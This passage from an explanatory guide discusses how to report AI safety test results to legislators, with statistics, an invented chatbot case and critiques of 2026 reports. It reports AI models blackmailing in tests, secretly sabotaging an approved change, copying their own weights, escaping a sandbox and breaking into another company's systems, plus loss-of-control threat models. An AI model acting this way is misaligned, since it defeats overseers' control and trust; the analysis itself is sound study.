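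In July, nine countries and the European Union issued further guidance through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators include baselines, so that readers can tell whether a score of 10% is good or bad, and that they test models in conditions close to real use. Evaluators who adjust their prompts between runs should record each change, the reason for it and its effect. If Anthropic had published such a record for the blackmail test, legislators could have seen how much the prompts had to be adjusted to produce the behaviour.

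However, the network's guidance does not cover red-teaming, AI agents, or propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also leaves out how to interpret results. NIST's draft is limited to automated benchmarks. Most examples that alarm legislators come from the kinds of test the network left out. The blackmail test, for instance, was a propensity test of an AI agent.

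### An invented case, from first draft to final text

Suppose a safety report on a chatbot opens with this paragraph:

> At two in the morning, 15-year-old Ellie lay awake in the dark, hungry and ashamed, while her mother slept across the hall. She turned to the one friend who always answered. It coldly handed her a plan for starving herself and told her how to hide it. Dangerous replies like this have tripled since the last version. How many other Ellies are out there tonight?

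According to the company's records, Ellie was a character played by a tester. Testers held 2,000 conversations with the new model, each based on a different situation and designed to provoke a harmful reply. The model gave a harmful reply in three of them, while the previous model had given one in the same 2,000 situations. The author chose Ellie's conversation because it was the worst of the three.

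Three failures in 2,000 conversations is a rate of 0.15%. With so few failures, the true rate could be quite different, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.03% to about 0.44%. If the true rate were at the lower end, testers would see three or more failures only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, they would see three or fewer just as rarely.

This calculation treats the 2,000 conversations as independent. Suppose the testers had used 100 situations 20 times each, and all three failures had come from one. They would have found one risky situation in 100, and the share of all such situations that can cause a failure could be anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* makes a related distinction between a model's performance on a fixed set of questions and on the wider population of similar questions.

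"Tripled" accurately describes the counts, but the evidence does not show that the new model's failure rate tripled. If both models had the same failure rate, each of the four failures would be equally likely to come from either model, and a split at least as uneven as three to one would happen about 63% of the time. The new model's failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the old model's to more than 150 times as high. The company would need about 16,000 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real tripling from 0.05% to 0.15%.

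The test also doesn't show how often such replies occur in ordinary use, which depends, as with the blackmail test, on how often similar situations arise. The rate in ordinary use could be higher than the test rate, because real teenagers may talk to the chatbot for longer than the testers did, or in ways the testers didn't think of.

The draft also leaves out how the failure happened, which is the most useful detail in the records. The tester gave Ellie's age in the first message. About 60 messages later, the software replaced the early part of the conversation with a summary that omitted her age. The model then offered a strict fasting plan that the company allows for healthy adults. An engineer who knows this can make sure summaries keep the user's age, then rerun the test.

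| Detail in the draft | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ellie is 15 | Keep | The failure happened because the software lost her age |
| The chatbot told her how to hide the plan | Keep | Secrecy would make the harm worse, since her family would notice later |
| The time, the darkness and the sleeping mother | Cut | They add feeling but had no part in the failure |
| "Coldly" | Cut | It implies an attitude that nobody observed |
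| "Tripled" | Replace with both counts | Chance could easily explain the difference |
| "How many other Ellies" | Replace with a plain statement | Nobody knows the rate in ordinary use |

The final text could be:

> In a safety test, a chatbot gave a tester posing as a 15-year-old girl a dangerous fasting plan and advice on hiding it from the people she lived with. The tester gave the girl's age in the first message, but about 60 messages later the software replaced the early part of the conversation with a summary that left it out, and the chatbot answered as if she were an adult. A paediatrician judged that a 15-year-old who followed the plan for two weeks could need hospital treatment. This was the worst of 3 harmful replies in 2,000 conversations designed to provoke them, a rate of 0.15% (95% interval: 0.03% to 0.44%). The previous model gave 1 harmful reply in the same 2,000 situations,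 too small a difference to show that the new model is worse. The missing age explains two of the three replies. The cause of the third is unknown, as is the rate of harmful replies in ordinary use.

This version is more than twice as long as the draft, which matters because officials read so little of what they receive. A writer with room for only two sentences should keep the first sentence of each paragraph. From these, readers will learn that this was a test, what the chatbot did, how often it happened and that the example was the worst one.

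The rewrite is still disturbing because it describes a chatbot helping a child hide a dangerous diet. The writer needs to remove only the part of the reader's reaction that comes from the dark bedroom and the false trend.

### Examples in two 2026 reports

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) mentions media accounts of people who became psychotic or died by suicide while using chatbots. It calls these cases isolated and says there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. It also cites OpenAI data in which about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs consistent with an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania.

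This passage is careful to present real cases, a rate and the main unknown together, but it doesn't give a comparison rate for people who never use chatbots. Some of them also have such a crisis in any given week, so readers can't tell whether 0.07% is unusually high. They may be alarmed by 490,000 or dismiss 0.07% as negligible, depending on which figure they notice.

Bengio and colleagues also cite OpenAI's figures on unusual attachment to ChatGPT. Possible signs of it appear among 0.15% of weekly users and in 0.03% of messages. A writer could try to alarm readers by quoting the first figure or reassure them by quoting the second.

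Other examples in the same document give readers less information. Bengio and colleagues quote a user who said an early version of a chatbot had threatened to blackmail, hack and ruin them. They say the chatbot "occasionally" produced threats, but don't say in how many conversations. They also write that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. If the clinicians had previously found tumours in 30 of every 100 patients, they could now be finding them in about 28, if 6% is a share of the earlier rate, or in 24, if it means percentage points.

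Lynch and colleagues come closer to covering the full list in their summer 2026 study, which Anthropic published. They explain that they invented situations where a failure would be harmful, ran models through them, and searched the transcripts for compelling cases. They also discuss what the harm would have been in each main case. For example, if Gemini 3.1 Pro's sabotage had stayed secret, the fictional team would have released a model that they wrongly believed contained a change they had approved.

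Lynch and colleagues chose their main transcripts from runs in which the model did not mention that it might be in a test. This was sensible, but it makes the featured transcript less typical, because Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned the possibility in most of its runs. They report this, so readers can take it into account.

Their intervals account for chance variation between runs but not for mistakes by GPT-5.5, the model that sorted the transcripts into categories. They also don't say how many situations they tried and abandoned, so readers can see how often the sabotage recurs in this situation but not how unusual the situation was among those tried.

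### Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

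Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in "several hundred attempts", while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Readers cannot work out a precise success rate for Mythos Preview from these figures, since 181 successes would be 60% of 300 attempts but 26% of 700. They can still compare the models if both made similar numbers of attempts, because chance could easily explain a difference of 3 to 1 but not one of 181 to 2.

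A footnote adds that the test left out Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that keeps hostile code away from the rest of the computer. The 181 successes were therefore not 181 ways to take over an ordinary user's machine. Carlini and colleagues separately describe a case in which Mythos Preview combined four flaws to escape a browser's sandbox. That case shows that the model can escape a sandbox, but not how often it succeeds.

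A less quotable result is easier to weigh because it includes the number of attempts. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source software. Mythos Preview gained full control of ten programs, and two earlier models gained full control of none. Ten in 7,000 is 0.14%, with a 95% interval of about 0.07% to 0.26%. Carlini and colleagues don't give that interval, but readers can calculate it from the two counts.

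Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in a run that cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, and that the whole search took 1,000 runs and cost just under $20,000. An official worried about cheap hacking should use the larger figure, although it also paid for several dozen other findings.

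Carlini and colleagues base their claim to have found thousands of serious flaws partly on a sample. Human experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues say that if that rate holds for the rest, there are more than a thousand further critical flaws. But they send the most severe findings to human reviewers first, so the 198 may not be representative.

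More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published digital fingerprints of some of the documents. These let anyone check later that Anthropic already had a document in April, but they are not evidence that its contents are correct. For secret results, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing its statement in the report. This would help a legislator more than a fingerprint, because she could rely on an outside judgement before the details became public.

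Outside reviews followed. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model directly, and its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models". In June 2026, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, from the research group Epoch AI, compared the company's claims with all the public evidence the group could find. The review distinguishes finding flaws from building attacks that use them, two skills that are easy to confuse.

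Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in building attacks, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Even the low end supports Anthropic's claim of a jump. Epoch says some people had seen no advantage over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview or because the tests were too easy to separate the two models. A report should therefore name the exact model version that produced an example.

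The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was about 3.6 times the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to help find them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. To tell whether the newer model or the funding explains the increase, someone would have to test an old and a new model on the same code with the same budget.

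Epoch also reports that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used piece of software that people had already checked with several AI tools. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than earlier tools. Epoch takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws. But curl is a single, unusually well-checked project, so it is as weak a guide to software in general as the OpenBSD flaw is.

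The table shows how much readers learn about one prominent example from each of the three original documents.

| What readers need | Mental health crises in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Sabotage in Lynch and colleagues | Firefox attacks in Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| How found and chosen | Media accounts; choice not explained | Yes, except the number of situations tried | Flaws that the earlier model had found |
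| Number of trials or users | Weekly users | 20 runs per model | "Several hundred" for the earlier model |
| Rate with uncertainty | Rate only | Both | Neither, only counts |
| Comparison | None | Eleven other models | One earlier model |
| Real or constructed | Real | Constructed | Real flaws, with some defences removed |
| Severity | Type of crisis, but not outcomes | Discussed for the fictional company | Separates full attacks from partial ones |
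| What is unknown | Whether chatbots cause the crises | Whether the model would act this way outside a test | Details of most other flaws, until they are patched |

None of the three gives a full set, and what they most often leave out is a precise rate with a fair comparison. The two numbers in a rate take up less space than most of the stories.

### Risks with no observed rate

Some of the most serious warnings concern events that have never happened, such as humans permanently losing control of an AI system. A writer cannot give a rate for these events, and cannot infer one from the absence of failures. If testers see no failures in 2,000 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15% (three divided by the number of trials). Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million trials, and even those would provide little evidence about a situation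 that the testers could not reproduce.

A writer can describe the steps that would have to happen for harm to occur and the evidence for each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) lists three conditions for a loss of control: AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. Some of the evidence is specific. In one laboratory study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to a new server, but other tests found that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers.

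Each piece of evidence needs a date. Bengio and colleagues used research published before December 2025 and concluded that systems at that time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face the following summer, so anyone who quotes the earlier conclusion should also mention the break-in.

The range of expert opinion should come next. Bengio and colleagues say it is very wide, since some experts call such scenarios implausible and others take even human extinction seriously, but they give no numbers. Evan Hubinger and Elon Musk have given numbers, but these can't simply be used as the two ends of a range, because Musk's estimate, as Ted Cruz recalled it, had no time limit, and people who announce such numbers may not be typical of experts. A useful range comes from asking everyone in a group the same question, with a stated outcome and date, and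 telling readers who was in the group.

Averaging the experts' answers would hide their disagreement. If half say 10% and half say 0.1%, the average is about 5%, which none of them believes. Showing which condition they disagree about is more informative. According to Bengio and colleagues, experts differ over what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Some sceptics doubt that AI will ever have the necessary abilities, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. A legislator can do something about the disagreement over monitoring, for example by funding tests of it.

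A short passage on the subject might read:

> Nobody has observed a permanent loss of control over an AI system, so there is no rate to report. Such a loss would require a system that can evade oversight, tends to do so, and has access to something important, such as a power grid. In 2026, AI agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers, which shows some of the necessary ability. Experts disagree about how likely the rest is. Some think monitoring would stop such a system in time, while others think a capable system could avoid detection.

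The passage could also include what evidence would change each side's mind, as McCaslin and colleagues recommend for test results. Experts who disagree about monitoring could agree in advance on a trial in which AI agents attempt hidden sabotage, and on the share of attempts a monitor would have to catch. The next edition could then report an observed rate for that one step, along with the number of attempts, though there would still be no observed rate for the catastrophe itself.
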